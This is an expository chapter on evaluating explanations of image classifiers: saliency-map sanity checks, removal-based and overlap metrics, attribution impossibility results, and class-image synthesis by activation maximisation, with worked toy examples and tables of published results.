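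A token's position may also not be where its information came from. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, examined this in five ImageNet classifiers that average their final grid. As in the CAM formula, a class's logit in these networks is the average of the logits that the final layer would give each cell separately. Karjauv computed these local logits for every class and counted how often the correct class had the highest logit in at least one cell outside the object's bounding box. Karjauv also made a second count using images in which the object was covered.

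| Network | Type | Whole image | Object covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| EfficientNet | convolutional | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| Swin | transformer | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | transformer | 90.3% | 37.9% |

In the two transformers, background cells gave the object's class in about nine out of ten images, but in fewer than four out of ten once the object was covered. Karjauv attributes the drop to attention having carried information from the object into the background cells. Covering the object also makes the image unnatural, which could explain part of the drop but is unlikely to explain most of it, since ResNet-50 fell by only 6 points under the same treatment. EfficientNet fell by 31 points, which suggests that large receptive fields can have a similar effect in convolutional networks.

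This makes the exactness of CAM and HiResCAM less useful. On Swin, the map can show each cell's contribution to the logit correctly and still highlight a patch of sky whose token contains information about the bird beside it. To find out whether the sky itself matters, an analyst has to change the image, for example by covering the bird and computing the map again.

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scores an image by its similarity to text that the user supplies, rather than against a fixed list of classes. The map therefore depends on the wording, and "a dog" and "a photo of a boxer" can give different heatmaps for the same picture. Training an ordinary linear classifier on the model's output, without changing the model, avoids this. Karjauv trained such classifiers for CLIP and for several models trained without labels, then applied them to each cell. With DINOv2, the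 best of these models, at least one cell on the object had the correct class as its top answer 93.5% of the time. However, the resulting maps explain the new classifier's decisions, and CLIP may use other parts of the image when it matches a picture to a caption.

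## Testing a saliency map against the model

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no network and no training data, yet its output can look very much like a saliency map. To tell whether a saliency map explains the network or just shows edges, an analyst has to change the network or the image and see how the map and the class score change. It makes sense to check first whether the map depends on the network at all, and then whether it picks out the right pixels.

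### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps with edge detectors and proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and recomputes the map for the same image and class. If the map stays the same, it can't help explain what the network learned.

In the main version of the test, the analyst randomises the network from the output layer down towards the pixels and compares the new map with the original after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet network. Another version randomises a single layer and leaves the rest trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

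There are several ways to measure how similar two saliency maps are. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels, with or without the signs of their values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. A third measure correlates the edge directions in each part of the two maps. As a check, Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps with pure noise, and every measure came out within 0.005 of zero.

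Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. For one network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the one the same architecture produced with entirely random weights.

A network with one random filter, a ReLU and a sum shows how edges can appear in a saliency map without any training. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the ReLUs around it are on. In an even patch of sky, they are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At the edge of a roof, this pattern changes, and so does the gradient.

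The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. A bird's outline was still visible after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored. When signs were kept, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the image, which keeps the image's shapes in the map. Suppose each weight of a four-pixel linear classifier is randomly 2 or −2. For the image (0.9, 0.4, 0.9, 0.4), gradient times input without signs is then always (1.8, 0.8, 1.8, 0.8), the image at twice the brightness. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication keeps maps similar regardless of the weights.

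Even Grad-CAM's pass was not clear-cut. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were about as high as those of the two methods that failed.

Methods can also fail because they never use the class score. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) found in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that maps made by decomposing only the feature maps, as EigenCAM does, barely change when the classifier's final part is randomized.

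### Shuffling the labels

For the second test, the analyst trains another network of the same architecture on the same images, but with randomly shuffled labels. Large networks can memorise such labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs to more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but accuracy on new images stayed at chance. The analyst then compares the two networks' maps for the same test images.

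If a saliency map looks the same after the network is retrained on randomly assigned labels, it doesn't depend on any real relationship between images and labels. For example, a map of a CT scan that stays the same when the diagnoses are randomized doesn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis. This test is stricter than the first in one respect, because the comparison network has learned something, though nothing that holds for new images. It also requires a full training run.

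Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many values changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

### How much a pass or a failure proves

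Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of the failures come from the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network should respond to the strokes. A random network will probably respond to them too, so the two networks' maps may be similar and both correct. Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging the difference between the trained and random networks' maps over several tasks that use the same image.

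They therefore built tasks in which the right map should differ from a random network's. In one, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit, and another learned to identify the added shape. A third task paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and highlighted the relevant object.

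This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights, but the evidence is example maps judged by eye. It also doesn't make the method more reliable on ordinary photographs. Someone explaining a standard ImageNet classifier still can't tell its guided backpropagation maps from those of an untrained network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found faults in the scoring and in the randomisation itself. For each patch, SSIM multiplies two factors. One compares the patch's average brightness in the two maps, and the other compares contrast and pattern:

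$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(a, b) + \epsilon}{\mathrm{var}(a) + \mathrm{var}(b) + \epsilon}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the patch's values in the two maps and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes this factor and therefore the whole score very small. A random number generator that never looks at the network would pass almost perfectly. Gradient maps are noisy, so they have an unfair advantage over smoother ones.

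Randomising from the top also leaves part of the network intact. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random weights above them can't restore a response, so a faithful map should stay dark there. Strong responses also tend to survive. Suppose two groups contain the same number of feature-map values, but the values in one group are ten times as large, and all of them are given random weights. If the large values make a positive total contribution, the total from the small ones exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Shortcut connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, its 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values, so a faithful map should have changed only a little.

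Binder and colleagues compared these randomisation scores with the results of an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in which they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although it had done worse than them in the randomisation test. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among each layer's inputs, also did much better than those three methods in the occlusion test. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation can show whether a map responds to the weights, but not which of two methods that pass the test is better.

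Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One of their versions averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. This reduced the largest SSIM gap between methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, with the gradient methods losing most. The other version randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes,

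$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ and $\hat{e}$ are the maps before and after, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. Under this score, guided backpropagation ranked above both the gradient and SmoothGrad. But a map of random numbers, which should always come last, sometimes ranked above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, so the new ranking isn't reliable either. All the methods they tested changed at least somewhat with the weights and so passed as a yes/no test.

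A saliency method can also be made to pass the tests fairly easily. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a small change that lets gradient times input and LRP pass both tests. The change is to use the gradients of all the class logits instead of one, and to blank out pixels that the method treats as irrelevant. Grad-CAM passed too, but it still highlighted the strip that the modified VGG-16 could not use.

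These results support testing a saliency method by randomising the whole network, keeping the signs of the saliency values, and putting an edge detector and a noise map through the same comparison. A method fails if its map changes no more than the edge detector's output. If its map changes as much as the noise map, the method may just be noisy, so a further test is needed to check that the pixels it highlights matter to the model.

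### Removing the highlighted pixels

Unlike randomisation, deletion and insertion curves test the trained network itself. A deletion curve records the class score as pixels are removed from the full image, from most to least important according to the map. If the map is right, the score should fall early. An insertion curve records the score as pixels are added in the same order to a blank or blurred image, and here the score should rise early. The area under the curve, or the average score, summarises the result.

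A network needs a value for every pixel, so removing a pixel means replacing its value with another. The linear four-pixel classifier has margin $2x_1 - 2x_2 + 2x_4$, and gradient times input for the A image (0.9, 0.4, 0.9, 0.4) is (1.8, −0.8, 0, 0.8). Deleting pixels from the highest score to the lowest gives the order 1, 4, 3, 2.

| Fill colour | Start | Pixel 1 gone | Pixel 4 gone | Pixel 3 gone | Pixel 2 gone | Average | Average over all orders |
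|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| Grey (0.5) | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.24 | 1.4 |
| White (1) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.44 | 1.9 |

The same map, image and classifier can give opposite results depending on the fill. With a black fill, the margin falls at once and the map does far better than a random order, but with a white fill the margin rises and the map does worse than random.

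This is because gradient times input measures each pixel's contribution relative to black. Relative to white, the contributions are (−0.2, 1.2, 0, −1.2), which gives the deletion order 2, 3, 1, 4. Deleting to white in that order gives margins of 1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 2.0, which average 1.16, so this map passes the white test. A deletion curve thus partly tests whether the fill colour matches the map's baseline. A fair comparison of methods needs several fills and a random deletion order for each fill.

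On photographs, a patch of flat colour also creates new edges and shapes that the network never met in training. A falling score may mean that the patch hid important evidence or only that the image has become strange. The Remove and Debias (ROAD) test reduces this problem by filling each gap with a slightly noisy blend of its surroundings. It then compares removing the least important pixels with removing the most important ones, at several fractions $k$ of the image:

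$$\text{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} \Big( P_c(x_{\text{least},k}) - P_c(x_{\text{most},k}) \Big)$$

Both versions have lost the same number of pixels, so some of the damage from removal itself cancels out.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) reports results for VGG-16 that show how misleading removal scores can be. The first two scores below come from removing image regions or pixels in order of importance. The pointing game records how often the map's highest value falls on the labelled object. Occlusion maps are made by covering patches of the image and recording how far the classifier's score drops.

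| Map | Selectivity (lower is better) | Pixel flipping (higher is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 3.57 | 1.59 | 46% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 5.96 | 1.25 | 83% |
| Occlusion | 5.21 | 1.22 | 72% |
| Integrated gradients | 4.84 | 1.85 | 80% |
| Guided backpropagation, tuned layer | 3.28 | 2.30 | 88% |

Random maps did better than Grad-CAM++ and occlusion on both removal scores, and better than integrated gradients on one. This is probably because a random map removes pixels all over the picture, while Grad-CAM++ removes one compact region and leaves the rest looking natural. A removal score therefore means little without a random map's score to compare it with, and these results are not evidence that random numbers explain VGG-16 better than Grad-CAM++ does.

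### Average drop and other scores that trivial maps can win

Average drop is a common score in papers on Grad-CAM and its variants. The analyst multiplies the image by the map, which darkens everything the map leaves out, and measures the share of the class probability that this loses:

$$\text{AD} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; P_c(x) - P_c(x \odot L)\big)}{P_c(x)}$$

Here $L$ is the map rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the score is the average over many images. A lower score is meant to be better, but a map that equals 1 everywhere leaves the image untouched and so gets a perfect 0. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, point out that the score therefore never penalises a map for highlighting too much.

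A composite score, ADCC, was meant to close this loophole by also rewarding small maps and maps that stay similar when the method runs again on the masked image. It takes the harmonic mean of three parts,

$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{AD}}\right)^{-1}$$

where coherency is the correlation between the two maps and complexity is the map's average value. To beat it, Domeniconi and colleagues set every pixel of a map to 0.5, except for one at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying by this map only dims the photograph, so the network usually still recognises it. If the probability doesn't fall and the map stays the same on the second run, ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75, for a map that contains no information. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, this map scored about as well as real methods on both average drop and ADCC,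 while ROAD gave it a low score.

They also compared the scores on synthetic pictures of geometric shapes against busy backgrounds unrelated to the label. Average drop agreed least with how well a map matched the shape, and replacing it with ROAD in the composite gave the best agreement. This comparison assumes that the networks used the whole shape, but one corner might be enough to recognise a triangle. Still, the all-ones map is enough reason to distrust average drop on its own. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left average drop out of their evaluation because of a flaw that other researchers had identified in 2024, and used deletion and insertion instead.

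ROAD is also limited because it uses only a map's ranking of the pixels. A map with one sharp peak and a diffuse map get the same score if their rankings are identical.

### Retraining after removal

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a more computationally intensive solution to the problem of unnatural images, called remove and retrain (ROAR). As *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes it, the analyst removes the top-ranked share of pixels from every training image, trains a new classifier on the result, and repeats this for larger and larger shares. If the map found the important pixels, accuracy should drop sharply. Because the new classifier was trained on damaged images, the drop can't be due to their being unfamiliar. According to Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method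 Pair, Not the Model*, Hooker's team found that many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

That result is serious, but it concerns the information in the data more than the network that the maps came from. If pixels 1 and 4 are always equally bright in the training images, and the original classifier uses only pixel 1, a faithful map highlights pixel 1. When that pixel is removed, a new classifier can learn from pixel 4 and do just as well, so the faithful map fails the test. The new classifier can also learn from the shape of the removed region, for example when the missing pixels form the outline of a bird.

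A large drop in accuracy after retraining is good evidence that the highlighted pixels held information the others lacked. If accuracy drops only slightly, the map may have been wrong, or the remaining pixels may have contained the same evidence. The test requires training a separate network for each combination of method and share of pixels removed, so comparing five methods at five shares takes 25 networks.

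### Overlap with annotated objects

Many papers compare maps with boxes or outlines people have drawn around objects. Besides the pointing game, some measures divide the area shared by the map and the box by the area they cover together, and others calculate how much of the map's total value lies inside the box.

These scores can measure how useful a map is for finding objects, but not whether it is faithful to the network. If the network recognises trains by their tracks, as in the earlier example, a faithful map highlights the tracks and scores badly. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note that an unfaithful map can still highlight the object.

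Objects in ImageNet photographs also fill much of the frame, which makes them easy to hit. The random map in the VGG-16 results hit the object 46% of the time, so Grad-CAM++'s 83% is less impressive than it seems. In chest X-rays, where the findings are often smaller, Elangovan and Ting cite a benchmark in which seven saliency methods all located them significantly worse than radiologists did. The maps could have been wrong, or the networks could have used other parts of the image, and we can't determine which from overlap alone.

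### When methods disagree

Running a second attribution method on the same network takes little effort and often gives a conflicting explanation. Sarpong and Commey report a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Elangovan and Ting cite a survey in which 84% of practitioners had run into conflicting explanations.

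Elangovan and Ting show that such disagreement can change a conclusion about which network is more stable. They trained three networks of nearly equal accuracy to classify chest X-rays into five categories, and made maps before and after the final phase of training. They measured the overlap between the bright regions of the two maps, using only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. An overlap of 1 means the bright region did not move.

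| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM, which weights every cell of a feature map separately, but DenseNet201 looks the most stable with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods, so only the first two places change, though Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal. The difference between the methods is larger for some diagnoses. On COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

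Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. The black-baseline and white-baseline maps of the four-pixel classifier rank the pixels quite differently, yet both correctly describe the classifier relative to their baselines. Anyone who claims that "the network looks at the lungs" should therefore name the method used, and the claim is much safer if it holds for several methods.

### Logits that the probabilities don't determine

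Some problems would remain even with perfect tests. In 2020, Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret pointed out that the gradient of a logit can change without any change to the network's probabilities. Add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. Softmax then gives

$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{S_c}}{e^{g} \sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

so every probability stays the same on every image. But the gradient of the logit is now $\partial S_c / \partial x + \partial g / \partial x$, and $g$ can be almost anything.

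In the four-pixel classifier, let the logit of A be $x_1 - x_2 + x_4$ and the logit of B its negative. The gradient for A is (1, −1, 0, 1). Adding $5x_3$ to both logits changes it to (1, −1, 5, 1). Pixel 3 now has the largest value in the map, although it never affects the classifier's answer.

Class activation maps (CAMs) have the same weakness. Adding a number $v_k$ to every class's final-layer weight for each feature map $k$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged but adds $\sum_k v_k A^k$ to each class's heatmap. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both versions of the model.

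The shared term cancels in a map of the margin between two classes, and in a map of one logit minus the average of all the logits, so both avoid the problem. Comparing either map with the ordinary logit map shows how much the shared term matters in a given network. If the two look alike, this objection is weak for that network.

Sarpong and Commey add that people can also deliberately manipulate maps to show almost anything while hardly changing the prediction.

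### When attribution does no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two common inferences from a map are invalid for a large family of methods: that a positive value means increasing the feature would raise the score, and that a zero means the feature makes no difference.

The family includes every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the change in score from the baseline. It is linear if, when the network is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

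The problem appears even in a network whose input is a single pixel. If the pixel's brightness is 0.6 and the baseline is black (0), completeness requires the pixel's attribution to equal the score at 0.6 minus the score at 0, however the score varies between those two values.

| Score of the network | Attribution | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Score at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
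| $2x - 4\max(0,\, x - 0.45)$ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $2x - 2\max(0,\, x - 0.3)$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The pixel's attribution is 0.6 in all three networks. Slightly brightening the pixel raises the first network's score, lowers the second's and doesn't change the third's. Conversely, a network that always outputs 0.6 behaves exactly like the third near this image, but the pixel's attribution in it is 0.

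The theorem extends this to many features. Suppose a user wants to distinguish two kinds of behaviour near an image, such as a score that rises with a feature and a score that falls, and decides by any rule that looks only at the attribution. Sensitivity is the rule's lowest probability of recognising a falling score, across all the networks in question. Specificity is its lowest probability of correctly accepting a rising one. Then

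$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than a coin, fair or biased, can achieve. A rule that catches every falling network at least 90% of the time will wrongly flag some rising networks at least 90% of the time.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its current value, with some of the baseline outside that range. It also assumes that the set of possible networks includes functions that have the chosen behaviour near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere, which is true of ReLU networks of moderate size. The networks for which the rule fails are the same near the image as the ones the user has in mind. They differ only further away, where complete methods pick up changes that are irrelevant to the question.

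The theorem is narrower in scope than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they read it as proof that no attribution method can meet a few reasonable requirements. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, which correctly distinguishes the three one-pixel networks and, as Bilodeau and colleagues prove, can always detect sensitivity to small enough changes. Nor does it cover Grad-CAM, whose values needn't add up to a difference in scores. It is also a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the troublesome networks.

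Two further results suggest that the problem isn't confined to rare cases. For scores of the form $ax^n - x$ with a randomly drawn $a$, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of several real datasets and checked attributions against the actual effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance. Simpler methods such as the gradient could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The image features were single pixels, which have little effect on a photograph's score, so this experiment is weak evidence about maps that highlight whole regions.

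*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions with one number per feature can't describe even some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. The ReLU version of the four-pixel classifier poses a similar difficulty, since pixels 1 and 4 count only when both are bright.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question to answer, then running the network many times on inputs changed to test it. For the one-pixel networks, one can answer the question from the scores at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, but not from the attribution.

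## Synthesising an image that stands for a class

A saliency map explains the score of an existing image. An analyst can instead study what a network associates with a class in general by synthesising an image that gives the class the highest possible logit. Researchers call this activation maximisation, or feature visualisation when the target is a unit inside the network, such as one feature map. The highest-scoring images usually look like noise, so analysts add constraints to make them recognisable, which makes it hard to tell which parts of the image came from the network and which from the constraints.

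### Climbing the gradient

The analyst usually starts from random noise or from the average training image plus a little noise. At each step, every pixel moves slightly in the direction that raises the logit,

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The analyst repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The result is at best a local maximum, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out. No small change improves it, but a very different picture might score higher.

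The search may never settle unless something limits the pixel values. In the linear four-pixel classifier, each step adds the same multiple of (2, −2, 0, 2) to the image, so the margin keeps rising. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score, such as the squared norm $\lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$ that Simonyan and colleagues used. Each step then also pulls every pixel back towards zero, which represents the average training image. With $\lambda = 1$, the four-pixel image settles at (1, −1, 0, 1), which is half the weights. For a linear classifier, a class image made with this penalty therefore shows the weights correctly up to a scale factor.

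In a deep network, limiting the pixel values isn't enough to give a recognisable picture. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes how plain gradient ascent quickly produced images that no person could recognise but a network classified with over 99.99% confidence. The final image also depended on the random noise at the start, so one picture can give a narrow view of a class. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) addresses the related problem that a single unit may respond to several kinds of input. It is safer to make several class images from different starting points.

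### What each restraint adds

Smoothing discourages the speckle. The analyst can blur the image slightly after every step, or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels with the total variation,

$$\text{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|$$

Smoothing can also add features to the image that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose the four pixels are in a row, and we keep the norm penalty but also subtract the squared difference between each pair of neighbours. The class image changes from (1, −1, 0, 1) to about (0.43, −0.14, 0.14, 0.57). Pixel 3 is now as far above average as pixel 2 is below it. The classifier doesn't use pixel 3 at all, so it is bright only because its neighbour, pixel 4, is bright.

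The analyst can also apply random transformations, shifting, rotating or rescaling the image by a small random amount before each step. This maximises the average score over many versions of the image, which favours patterns that still raise the logit after small movements over those that depend on the exact position of every pixel. *SALVE* (2025) combines these transformations with a norm penalty and total variation, which is still a typical recipe.

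Another approach changes how the image is represented. Any picture is a sum of waves, in which low frequencies give broad areas of colour and high frequencies give fine detail. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert adjusted the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, and amplified the low frequencies. This Fourier parameterisation changes the path of gradient ascent so that it tends to end at a smoother picture, though any image is still possible. Together with random transformations, it became the standard method and the subject of most of the later tests.

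The standard method works less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, made class images for a vision transformer and found far more high-frequency content in them than in ImageNet photographs, which didn't happen with older networks such as VGG. They therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed rule. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Their method, MACO, sets all the magnitudes $r$ to their averages over natural photographs and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

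$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\, e^{i\varphi}\big), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{photographs}}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ reassembles it. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the search can still produce recognisable shapes. The only random transformations left are cropping and added noise. But half the numbers that describe a MACO image come from a photograph collection rather than from the classifier.

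Learned image generators are the strongest restraint. The analyst searches the inputs of a second network, trained to produce realistic pictures, for the one whose picture the classifier scores highest. Such pictures look convincing even for large classifiers, but Fel and colleagues argue that nobody can separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) includes a useful check, visualising networks trained on cut-up, recoloured or blurred photographs. If pictures for such a network still looked like ordinary photographs, their normal appearance would have to come from the generator.

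More recent methods guide a diffusion model, a type of image generator, with a text prompt. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that turning an image into a prompt loses information, although less is lost for classes, because their names can go straight into the prompt. The drawback is that a generator prompted with "white shark" can draw a good shark without any help from the classifier.

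### Separating the classifier from the restraint

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, discuss a probabilistic interpretation of activation maximisation, which makes the problem easier to see. By Bayes' rule, the most probable image for a class maximises

$$\log P(c \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The classifier supplies only the first term. The second is how likely an image is regardless of its class, and the restraint stands in for this term. If the second term has enough weight, the result will look natural whatever the classifier has learned.

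Fel and colleagues measured the trade-off on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, by removing restraints one at a time. Their plausibility score measures how far a class image lies from real images of the class, as represented in the network's intermediate layers.

| Restraints | Distance from real images | Logit reached |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with crops and noise | 617.9 | 5.05 |
| MACO with noise only | 680.1 | 8.18 |
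| MACO with neither | 707.3 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with transformations | 673.3 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 12.4 |

Within each method, the least natural images reached the highest logits. So the recognisable class images in publications differ noticeably from the images these networks score highest. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images to show a spurious cue, and that their own scores would then penalise it.

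When six other classifiers labelled the images, MACO images made for a ResNet got the intended label 82–97% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 20–64% for images from the standard Fourier method. This is good evidence that MACO images contain features that many networks use, but weaker evidence that they are faithful to one network, because an image that correctly displayed a quirk of that network would fail the test.

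An analyst can learn more by varying the restraints. A detail that appears under each of smoothing, random shifts and fixed magnitudes is more likely to come from the classifier than one that appears under only one of them. Repeating the procedure on a copy of the network with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps, shows what the restraint produces on its own.

### Why adversarial training gives clearer class images

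Adversarially trained networks need fewer restraints, and a linear example shows why. Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 0.2 to each of 100 pixels in a visible patch and 0.05 to each of 10,000 pixels scattered over the rest of the picture. With a norm penalty, gradient ascent changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, so each change raises the score in proportion to the squared weight. The patch contributes 100 × 0.04 = 4 parts and the scattered pixels 10,000 × 0.0025 = 25 parts, so about 86% of the increase comes from faint changes that look like noise.

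An adversary that can change every pixel by 0.01 can lower the score by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5 through the scattered pixels, but by only 0.2 through the patch. Training against this adversary therefore strongly discourages the scattered weights. Once they are close to zero, the same gradient ascent produces the patch and little else.

Deep networks show the same effect. Fel and colleagues link high-frequency patterns in class images to sensitivity to adversarial examples, and note that these patterns are less common in robust networks. Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features would predict this. A noisy class image may therefore represent an ordinary network more faithfully than a clear one.

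A clear class image from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 describes that network, though, not a standard ResNet-50. Such images also don't closely resemble photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a small detector to tell photographs from synthetic images made for a standard network. Without further training, it told photographs from synthetic images made for a robust ResNet-50 with 99.19% accuracy.

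### Class images of tissue and tumours

Researchers still use these techniques on current models. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (Zheng, Helian and colleagues, 2026) applies them to filters in a network that counts bacterial colonies. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) uses MACO to check whether moving a classifier's features in the direction of a phrase such as "vibrant blue plumage" produces matching pictures. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes a search for an image that represents the absence of evidence, meaning one that sends only zeros to the last layer.

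A thorough recent test of class images comes from pathology. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the output of UNI, a vision transformer for microscope images of tissue. One classifier distinguished nine tissue types in samples from colorectal cancer patients, and another distinguished eleven cancer types. The researchers synthesised images for each class by maximising its logit from random starting points, using a Fourier parameterisation and 8,192 steps per image.

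Four pathologists then labelled real scans and class images without working together. Gustav and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. On the nine tissue types, $\kappa$ was 0.75 for real scans and 0.31 for class images. The pathologists could often recognise fat from its large empty spaces and lymphocytes from their densely packed nuclei, but they had trouble telling connective tissue from smooth muscle. With the eleven cancers they did much worse. They confused breast cancer with kidney cancer and lymphoma with sarcoma, and agreed very little on the finer categories, although they agreed less on the real scans of these cancers too.

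The classifiers were accurate on both tasks. The cancer classifier may therefore use patterns that pathologists don't recognise, or the class images may fail to show the patterns it uses. Agreement between pathologists doesn't show which is the case. Gustav and colleagues treat agreement as a measure of how consistently pathologists interpret the images, rather than as a validation of the model. They describe the images as exploratory summaries, not causal explanations, and warn that the images depend on the architecture and the optimisation settings.

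### Do class images and photographs take the same path?

Geirhos and colleagues proposed a check that doesn't depend on how a class image looks. If a class image for "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate similar units to photographs of cats in the layers before the last. If it activates quite different units, the network computes the "cat" logit differently for the class image than for photographs.

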